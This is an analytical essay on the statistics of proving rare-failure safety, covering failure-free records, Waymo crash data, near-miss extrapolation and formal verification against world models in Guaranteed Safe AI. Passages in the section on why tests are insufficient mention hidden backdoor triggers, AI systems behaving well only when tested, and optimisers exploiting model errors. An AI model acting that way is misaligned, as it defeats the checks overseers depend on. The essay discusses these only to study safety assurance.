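### What a clean record says about the next one

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a record without failures should lead someone to expect. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After a time *t* without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will run for a further time *x* without one is

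$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Its chance of getting through the next 10 hours is 99%, and its chance of getting through the next billion hours is one in a million. If the warehouse robot completes its 300 trials without a collision, then by the same reasoning it has a 50% chance of completing another 300 without one, which is a day and a half of work.

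Unlike an observer with no prior opinion, an engineer who already had good reason to expect a very low failure rate would be more confident after the same 1,000 hours. But nearly all of that confidence would come from those earlier reasons, because 1,000 hours without a failure are about as likely at one failure in a million hours as at one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered growth models, models of redundant systems and the record of good engineering practice. They found that combining these supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of ultra-reliability for complex software. Testing can support claims on roughly the scale of the experience collected, so a tester with 10,000 hours of failure-free operation can make claims about failures that happen every few thousand hours. Designers can sometimes keep their claims within that range by giving the software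 a simple mechanical backup, if they have reason to think the two will not fail together.

### Starting from confidence that there are no faults

Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London, later developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for cases where engineers do have prior reasons for confidence. Few engineers could defend a full prior distribution over failure rates, so they specify only one or two numbers, and the method assumes the worst case for everything else. The cautious comparison of winter and summer driving by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues uses this kind of method.

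In the simplest version, an engineer states a confidence *c* that the system has no faults at all and can never fail. Among the remaining possibilities, the worst is a failure probability just above the limit $p_0$. A lower one would satisfy the claim, and a much higher one would probably have caused a failure during testing. Putting all of the remaining $1-c$ just above the limit gives the smallest possible confidence, after *n* clean runs, that the failure probability is at most $p_0$:

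$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)(1-p_0)^n}$$

For an engineer who starts with 90% confidence, the results are as follows.

| Limit on the failure probability | After 300 clean runs | After 1,000 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 92.4% | 96.1% | Over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 90.00% | 90.01% | 96.1% |
| One in a billion | 90.00% | 90.00% | 90.01% |

A thousand test runs without a failure are useful evidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs. But a million are almost no evidence that it fails less than once in a billion, because a system that failed slightly more often than that would still complete all million without a failure 99.9% of the time. An engineer who was 90% confident before the runs that the system met this limit would still be about 90% confident after them.

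With that starting point, reaching 95% confidence takes about $0.75/p_0$ clean runs instead of $3/p_0$, but a limit ten times lower still takes ten times as many runs. An engineer who starts at 50% needs $2.9/p_0$, nearly the full $3/p_0$.

The prior helps more with predictions about the future. A similar worst-case calculation, again starting from 90%, gives at least a 97% chance that a failure-free period will be followed by another of the same length, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion. Some chance that the system is perfect makes a large difference over a long future, because a perfect system never fails.

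The starting figure therefore needs a good justification. For a short program that triggers an emergency stop, an engineer might justify it with the program's simple design and a formal proof. It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that a neural network steering among people will never hit anyone. A single collision would also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, because a system with no faults can't fail.

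### What 271 million driverless miles show

A large fleet gathers experience much faster than a test programme. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
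|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | About 58 | About 3 |

Waymo's driverless cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a gap too large for chance to explain. The human figure is adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* independently examines about 50 million of the company's driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

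The result for serious crashes is also strong, although it is based on only about three events. The upper bound for three events is 7.75, which would still be 87% fewer serious crashes than the 58 expected. This calculation assumes that the human benchmark is exact.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in them. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, one would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If none of Waymo's serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes is 1.10 per 100 million miles, the same as the national death rate. The bound rises to 1.75 with one fatal crash and to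 2.9 with three.

Even the national rate is an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways, country roads and old cars. It also counts each death once, whereas a fatal crash between two cars goes on the record of both. This difference in counting matters when a single event can move the bound by more than half. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after another car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. That crash falls outside the period and the cities in the data, but a count that includes crashes regardless of fault would have to include one like it.

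The fall in injuries could stand in for the missing data on deaths if Waymo cars' injury crashes were as likely to kill as those of human drivers, but the mix of crashes is different. Nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo cars are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark. The cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. Crashes between cars travelling in the same direction tend to be less deadly, so the death rate may have fallen further than the injury rate. It could also have fallen less if the cars have a rare fault that human drivers don't share.

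More driving can settle whether the cars' death rate is below the national average. If their true rate is 80% lower, a test that allows two deaths in about 570 million miles, roughly twice the present distance, would have an 87% chance of showing that it is below average. The safety researcher Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that a test allowing no deaths would need about 300 million miles, or about 20 years at the 50,000 rides a week the company then provided. The fleet has since grown so much that it has already covered nine tenths of that distance.

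Waymo's totals also combine all its software releases, so the distance relevant to a rare fault in the latest version is much shorter than 271 million miles.

Fleet records can measure injuries well and will probably bound ordinary road deaths soon. They are still far too short to demonstrate ultra-reliability. At an average of 25 mph, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving, but ruling out a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

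### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, and a tester can collect them without anyone being hurt. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that uses the most extreme events on record to predict even more extreme ones. Engineers use it to choose the height of flood defences.

The theory rests on a result about maxima. Take the largest of many independent measurements from the same distribution, and repeat this for many batches. If those maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into any stable pattern as the batches grow, the pattern must belong to one family, the *generalised extreme value* distribution:

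$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here *μ* gives the typical size of a maximum, *σ* its spread, and *ξ* how quickly larger values become rare. If *ξ* is negative, there is a largest possible value, while if it is positive, very extreme values remain fairly likely.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for cars. Analysts measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a time below zero corresponds to a crash. They take the shortest times on record, reverse the sign so that the shortest becomes the largest, and fit the distribution $G$ to them. The probability of a crash is then $1-G(0)$.

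Suppose the warehouse robot's makers record its smallest clearance from a person each working day. It is typically about 60 centimetres, with a *σ* of 6 centimetres. A clearance of zero is a collision.

| Value of *ξ* | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Never |
| 0 | One day in 22,000, or one run in 4.4 million |
| 0.1 | One day in 1,000, or one run in 205,000 |

With a hundred days of records, we could estimate *ξ* only to within about 0.15, which is too imprecise to distinguish between these three predictions. A robot that meets the one-in-a-million target and one that falls short of it by a factor of five may have nearly identical records of near misses.

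More data would narrow the range, but the method also assumes that collisions continue the pattern of the near misses. That is plausible when a collision is just a closer pass than usual, such as when the robot detects a worker and brakes, but stops later the wetter the floor is. The assumption fails when collisions have a different cause. If the robot's cameras don't detect a worker crouching in reflective strips, it doesn't brake. The recorded near misses involve workers it did detect, so the fitted curve describes only how well it avoids them. He and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not hold in most practical cases, and that errors in the fitted values add uncertainty. A high estimate from near misses is a useful early warning, but a low one is little evidence about failures of other kinds.

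### Who is exposed during the test

If a machine's failure probability is exactly at the limit $p_0$, a test of $3/p_0$ runs will contain three failures on average. A stricter limit therefore makes the test longer but doesn't reduce the expected harm from testing a machine at that limit. A test on the public would kill about three people on average if each failure killed one person, and 3,000 if each killed a thousand.

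The robot's makers can use a padded dummy, but testing cars in a city puts people at risk. He and colleagues say real-world testing does not scale because of the danger to life and property, as well as the cost and time. For driverless cars, the fair comparison is with the human drivers they replace, who would also have killed about three people over the same distance. If the cars are safer, testing them in traffic saves lives. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument depends on the cars being safer from the start, which the test driving is meant to establish. It also leaves open the question of consent, since pedestrians, unlike passengers, have no say in whether they encounter the cars.

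Some catastrophes allow few trials or none. Suppose a fleet operator has sent out 100 software updates, and none has made all its cars fail at once. Each update counts as one trial for that kind of failure, however many miles the cars drive afterwards. If the updates are comparable, the upper bound on the chance that the next one causes such a failure is 3%. An untried system that could not recover from its first serious failure has no earlier trials to count. Engineers can test its parts, but they have to argue from a model how the parts would fail together.

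### Accepting a bounded risk

One reply is that the question sets too high a standard. Nobody can prove that a car will never crash, and people accept cars, aircraft and machines that occasionally kill. He et al. argue that developers should aim for *provable probabilistic safety*, a proof that the remaining risk is below a threshold society has agreed to, which developers then lower as the system improves. They cite thresholds of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle goods. For driverless cars, they cite a survey in which half of respondents would accept a crash rate of 5 in 10 million per head of population.

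For many machines, physical testing can show that failures are as rare as people would require. For example, confirming that a robot fails on no more than one in 10,000 items takes about 30,000 items handled without a failure, which the robot could complete in 83 hours at ten seconds each.

For aircraft, the accepted threshold is the one that Butler and Finelli showed to be out of reach. He and colleagues propose to close the gap with simulation and with formal proofs for some situations. For the situations that remain, they show that the risk is below the threshold *θ* if

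$$\text{simulated failure rate} + e_{\text{sampling}} + e_{\text{system}} + e_{\text{surroundings}} < \theta$$

where the three errors come from the limited number of simulated runs, from differences between the simulated and the real machine, and from differences between their surroundings. More computing shrinks only the first. For a threshold of one in a million, bounding the other two would again take about 3 million random pairs. He and colleagues call measuring these two errors challenging and suggest lines of research, so their condition sets out what a proof would need without yet supplying one.

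A threshold on average risk also doesn't distinguish between many small accidents and one enormous one. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. A one-in-ten chance each year of a single event that kills 366,400 people would have the same average toll. The road deaths occur in thousands of separate crashes, so a year of records measures their rate to within a few per cent. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of the single event is no more than one in ten would take 29 years without such an event.

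## Does verifying a system against a world model avoid the limits of testing?

A tester who treats a machine as a black box can learn its failure rate only by running it and counting failures. Engineers usually know more about the machine and its surroundings, such as how hard a warehouse robot can brake and that people can't walk through shelves. They could use this knowledge to prove that the robot stays safe in situations nobody has tried. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals for doing this with AI systems, including ones far more capable than a warehouse robot.

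### World model, specification and verifier

The programmer David Dalrymple described an early version of this approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published under the online name davidad. It separates three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: modelling the world and recording what people want from it, planning with that model, and acting in real time. The model is a set of possible worlds, and a plan has to be acceptable in all of them.

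*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general scheme, with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves, relative to the world model, either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of harm is within some bound.

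For the warehouse robot, the world model would cover how the robot brakes, what its sensors detect and how people can move. The specification would be that the moving robot never touches a person. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives an example with a probability in it, which counts only harm that the AI causes:

$$\Pr(\text{someone is harmed, but would not be if the AI did nothing}) < 10^{-4}$$

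Nobody has to trust the program that finds a proof, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker. A powerful AI could therefore search for the proof even if it might be deceptive.

They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data, such as the learned video simulators that some robotics labs use, is one step above having no world model. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. In their ranking of verifiers, ordinary tests are near the bottom.

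### Why its proponents think tests are not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can support a numerical bound on a system's failure rate. They write that if a driverless car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. "Probably" here means only 63% confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is three failures per million miles.

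They object that conditions may change. If human drivers get used to driverless cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the million miles will no longer be representative of driving conditions. They expect powerful AI systems to create new situations themselves, so they recommend assuming that conditions will change.

Testing is also limited for systems that someone is trying to break, or that behave differently when tested. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could hide a trigger for bad behaviour and make the trigger cryptographically hard to find. A capable system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. More test runs would not solve any of these problems, because test runs are not a random sample of what happens in use.

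Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for using theory to design safer machines, but a weaker one for certifying them by proof, because the 0.4% figure comes from counting bridges that failed.

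### What the proof leaves to be measured

A proof about the model applies to the real robot only while the warehouse behaves as the model allows. Let *b* be the proved bound on the probability of harm in a run, and *e* the probability that reality leaves the model during a run. In the worst case, every run that leaves the model ends in harm, so

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le b + e$$

Suppose the makers prove that *b* is at most one in a billion. They then run 10,000 random validation trials, checking in each whether the robot, the floor, the sensors and the people stayed within what the model allows. If they did in every trial, then by the rule of three *e* is at most 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The bound on harm is also about 3 in 10,000, and the proved bound on *b* makes up one 300,000th of it.

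| Clean validation trials | Total if *b* is one in 1,000 | Total if *b* is one in a million | Total if *b* is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.1% | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Once *b* is well below *e*, a better proof makes no difference. The makers could have reached the same 3 in 10,000 with 10,000 collision-free trials and no proof. The proof also has a disadvantage, because even a harmless departure from the model spoils a validation trial. But counting harmless departures lets the makers discover an error in the model before it hurts anyone.

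Validation trials are also a poor way to check probabilities inside the model. Suppose the proof relies on a sensor failing only once in a billion runs. If the sensor really fails once in 100,000, there is still a 90% chance that 10,000 trials will contain no sensor failure. The makers would need separate evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure, or a model that allows the sensor to fail more often.

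Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for single steps, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each of *n* steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A five-minute delivery with ten steps a second has 3,000 steps, so an error rate of one in a million per step allows a 0.3% chance of harm per run. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require an error rate below one in 3 billion per step. Showing that takes 9 billion steps without an error, which is 3 million runs. The calculation correctly includes uncertainty about the model in the guarantee, but someone still has to find $\varepsilon$.

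The specification can also be wrong. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is incomplete. The warehouse specification covers contact with the robot, but not a worker who is startled by it and falls off a ladder. If such cases matter, the bound needs a third term for harms the specification leaves out.

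### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that when developers verify a system against a world model, the problem remains and "you've just moved it around a bit". They now have to convince people that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time examining specific dangers directly. Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the physical process of landing on Mars.

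The critics are right about where the risk ends up, because with a good proof *e* makes up nearly all of the bound. But moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve, as Nora Ammann, a co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be correct even though it doesn't predict the exact temperature. The proof needs a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything that can happen in reality, and possibly more.

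Such a model can work well for people's movements. Suppose it allows people to walk in any direction and turn at any moment, at up to 2 metres per second. The robot also travels at 2 metres per second, and it takes 0.1 seconds to react and one second to brake to a halt. It covers 1.2 metres in that time, and a person covers at most 2.2. If the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 3.4 metres, it will always have stopped before they touch. This proof doesn't depend on predicting where people will go, and it still holds if they become bolder around robots, so it avoids the problem in the million-mile example.

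The extra caution makes the robot slower. If the model also has to allow for people running at 5 metres per second, the distance grows to 6.7 metres, and the robot will be stationary for much of the day.

The makers would still have to measure whether the brakes perform as assumed, whether anyone ever moves faster than the limit, and above all how often the sensors miss a person within 3.4 metres. They can't solve the sensor problem by making the model more permissive, because a model that allows the sensors to miss anyone at any time also allows collisions, and no useful policy can pass the check. The model has to rule out some misses, and the makers need evidence that those don't occur. A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. That criticism is too harsh when applied to modelling how people move, but much fairer when applied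 to modelling whether a camera detects them.

Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, but a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. A crude model can therefore be useful, but a robot can win at table tennis while missing many shots. Ammann acknowledges that the simplification has no certified limit on its error.

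The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. One proposal was for DNA synthesis machines that verify a sequence is safe before making it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that, instead of simulating a human body, a verifier could compare every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, which is acceptable in an over-approximation. The task is much smaller than the one Hatfield-Dodds describes, but the verifier's developers would need to measure how often its predictions miss a pair that does let a virus in, and show that a sequence can't do harm by another route.

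### Short horizons and a backup controller

Dickson expects guarantees to hold over short periods at best. Ammann answers that a short period can be enough if the robot always has a safe fallback. In the *black-box simplex architecture*, a capable main controller drives the robot, and a simple backup controller can bring it to a safe stop. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still recover afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, which is safe because the previous check showed that it can recover from there.

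The verifier therefore doesn't have to analyze the main controller, which can be a large neural network. Looking only a second or two ahead makes each proof easier. It also stops small errors in the model from building up, because each check starts from fresh sensor readings. But the model still has to be right at every check, and a robot that does 200 five-minute runs a day makes 600,000 checks.

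The makers would need to measure how often the backup fails when called, which they can do by triggering it deliberately. Suppose the robot calls the backup once in 1,000 runs, according to its records. If the makers trigger 3,000 stops and all succeed, the backup's failure probability is at most 0.1%, so failed stops occur in at most about one run in a million. Establishing that limit from ordinary runs alone would have taken a thousand times as many trials.

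This is an advantage of breaking a system into parts, provided the staged stops resemble the real ones. But the figure excludes every run in which the verifier fails to detect the danger and never triggers the backup.

### How often does a monitor miss?

A *runtime monitor* watches for signs that the model no longer matches reality. If the sensor data stop matching the model's predictions, the monitor switches the robot to a more cautious policy. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a runtime monitor, with a trustworthy backup, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

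The same commenter on Ammann's post thought monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That would be true of a guarantee about the world. A guarantee about a model leaves *e* uncontrolled, and *e* is what a monitor can reduce. Let *m* be the share of departures from the model that the monitor misses or notices too late, and *f* the share of the remaining ones in which the fallback fails. Then

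$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le b + e\,\big[m + (1-m)f\big]$$

Suppose *e* is 3 in 10,000, the monitor misses 10% of departures, and the fallback fails in 1% of the rest. The bound then falls from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100,000.

If departures occur in 3 runs out of 10,000, a failure rate of one in a million runs requires the monitor and fallback together to fail in no more than one departure out of 300. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 900 departures, all handled safely, and the makers would need about 3 million runs to see that many.

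Testers could instead cause departures from the model by oiling the wheels or covering a camera. Staged faults are a good way to test a monitor, but they include only faults that somebody thought of. The monitor may also miss what the robot misses. When the cameras fail to detect a worker in reflective strips, the data look the same as they would for an empty aisle, which the model allows. A second type of sensor helps only if it detects people the cameras miss.

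Some departures from the model also become visible too late. The first sign of an oily floor may be that the wheels slip during braking, when the robot is already close to someone. The makers therefore have to measure whether the monitor reacts and how long before a collision it does so.

A more sensitive monitor misses less but raises more false alarms. With 3,000 checks per run, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per check would interrupt about a quarter of all deliveries.

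### One model for many policies

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of guaranteed safe AI can reuse a good specification and verification method across systems, whereas testers have to repeat a set of tests for each new system. Validation trials could be reusable too. If 10,000 trials bound the model's error at 3 in 10,000, developers could verify ten policies against that model and claim the same bound for each. Testing all ten directly would take 100,000 trials. The ten claims would share a single 5% risk of error, because they all depend on the same validation.

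But this works only if *e* is the same for every policy. It can change with the states a policy visits, as can the measured limits on the mismatch between simulated and real paths. If the makers can show that no situation is more than ten times as common under a new policy as under the old one, the bound on *e* is ten times higher, at 3 in 1,000. If they can't show any such limit, they have no bound for the new policy.

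### Physical laws

The rule of three uses only the trial results, so it would give the same bound for a model based on Newton's laws as for one based on guesswork, although nobody thinks they are equally likely to fail. Physicists have tested those laws in a vast range of situations unlike any warehouse, and no series of robot trials could provide comparable evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that our best physical theories are completely accurate in some domains. A verifier can rely on the theories in those domains if the specification also requires the system to stay within them.

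This is the strongest reason to think that a world model can support claims beyond the reach of testing. The makers can divide *e* into parts for the physical laws, the measured quantities, the sensors and the people, and the first part is close to zero. For a robot braking on a level floor, the stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where *v* is its speed, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, a robot stops in 1 metre if *μ* is 0.2, but needs 4 metres if oil has lowered it to 0.05. The formula holds on both floors. Centuries of physics provide no information about whether someone spilled oil this morning, so most of *e* remains.

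Physical laws help the makers most when they can design the uncertain parts out. Young proposes safety limits that are enforced physically, regardless of the state of the software. A 200-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres per second carries 400 joules. If its gearing cannot exceed 0.3 metres per second, it carries at most 9 joules, even if its cameras miss something. This would not prevent every contact, so the makers would have to change their claim from "never touches anyone" to "never hits anyone hard". They would also need evidence that the gearing can't fail and that 9 joules can't injure anyone in a narrow aisle, where the robot might crush a person against a shelf.

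### Policies that exploit the model's errors

An optimiser looks for whatever scores best in the model, and some options score well because the model is wrong about them. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes that all take the same time, and the model's estimates are typically off by 5 seconds in either direction. The average error is zero, but the route with the best estimate will look about 16 seconds faster than it is.

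The same thing can happen to a safety claim. Suppose the model assumes the floor by the loading door is always dry, but it is wet one day in ten. In the validation trials, only one run in 1,000 crosses that floor at full speed, so reality departs from the model in one run in 10,000. There is a 37% chance that the error never appears in 10,000 trials, in which case the makers would put *e* at 3 in 10,000 or less. But if crossing the wet patch at full speed saves time, an optimised policy may do it on every run. Reality then departs from the model in 10% of runs, over 300 times the stated bound.

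Every proof about this policy could be correct, because the floor is dry in the model. Robots that learned to slide along simulated walls exploited a simulator in much the same way. A comment on the Open Agency Architecture warns that a system capable of finding a suitable policy would put "adversarial pressure on your theorem". Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar risk for specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm may stop tracking it once a system optimises against that measure.

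Developers can fix the policy first and then run fresh validation trials with it. The bound then applies to the states that this policy visits, but they have to repeat the trials after every retraining. They can safely use one validation for several policies only if those policies have little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

The Open Agency Architecture offers another defence by requiring a policy to be safe in every model in the set. A verified simulator exposes the policy to unfavourable outcomes during training. If one of the models has a wet floor by the loading door, the dangerous route fails the check. This makes model errors harder to exploit, because an error has to be present in every model. It doesn't help if everyone who contributed to the set overlooked the hazard by the door.

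Ammann suggests limiting the optimiser's choice by having the verifier also prove that a solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI that proposes solutions can then only supply that one or refuse. Ammann intends this as a defence against an AI that hides something harmful in its answer, and it would also leave little room to pick the solution that best exploits the model. The method suits problems with a single correct answer, so it would not work for a robot policy, which has a vast number of acceptable versions.

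### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only within proved limits. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or operating robots in human environments. The field had to be one that scientists already understand, can measure in enough detail and can in principle predict. These criteria would favour systems with a small *e*.

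In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees under the applications part of the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency has since dropped its search for a team to develop specialised machine learning, because Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software controls or responds to physical processes. The existing projects will run to their scheduled end, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

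Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director and set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than predicted in the original thesis, so the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely in the time available, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

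Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. The thesis describes an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Software is a favourable case because engineers design both the program and the rules it runs by, so a model can match them closely. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a new funding call in which AI verifies the teams' products and a separate team uses AI tools to try to break into them.

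The stated reasons for the change of plan are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the cancelled round would have paid for more attempts to apply the method to physical systems, which could have shown how large *e* is in practice. Better tools for finding proofs mainly reduce *b*. Ammann expects AI to help people write better world models too, which could reduce *e*, though only observations of the real system can show by how much.

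The thesis still includes a move towards cyber-physical systems as the tools mature, in fields such as energy, transport and medical devices. Its examples still include robots in human environments. Some applications would only advise people, with guarantees relative to a formal model. Others would run automatically, and engineers would certify the main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller as a single system. According to the thesis, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme ends in late 2027, and its directors have not yet decided whether to open another call for applications that year.
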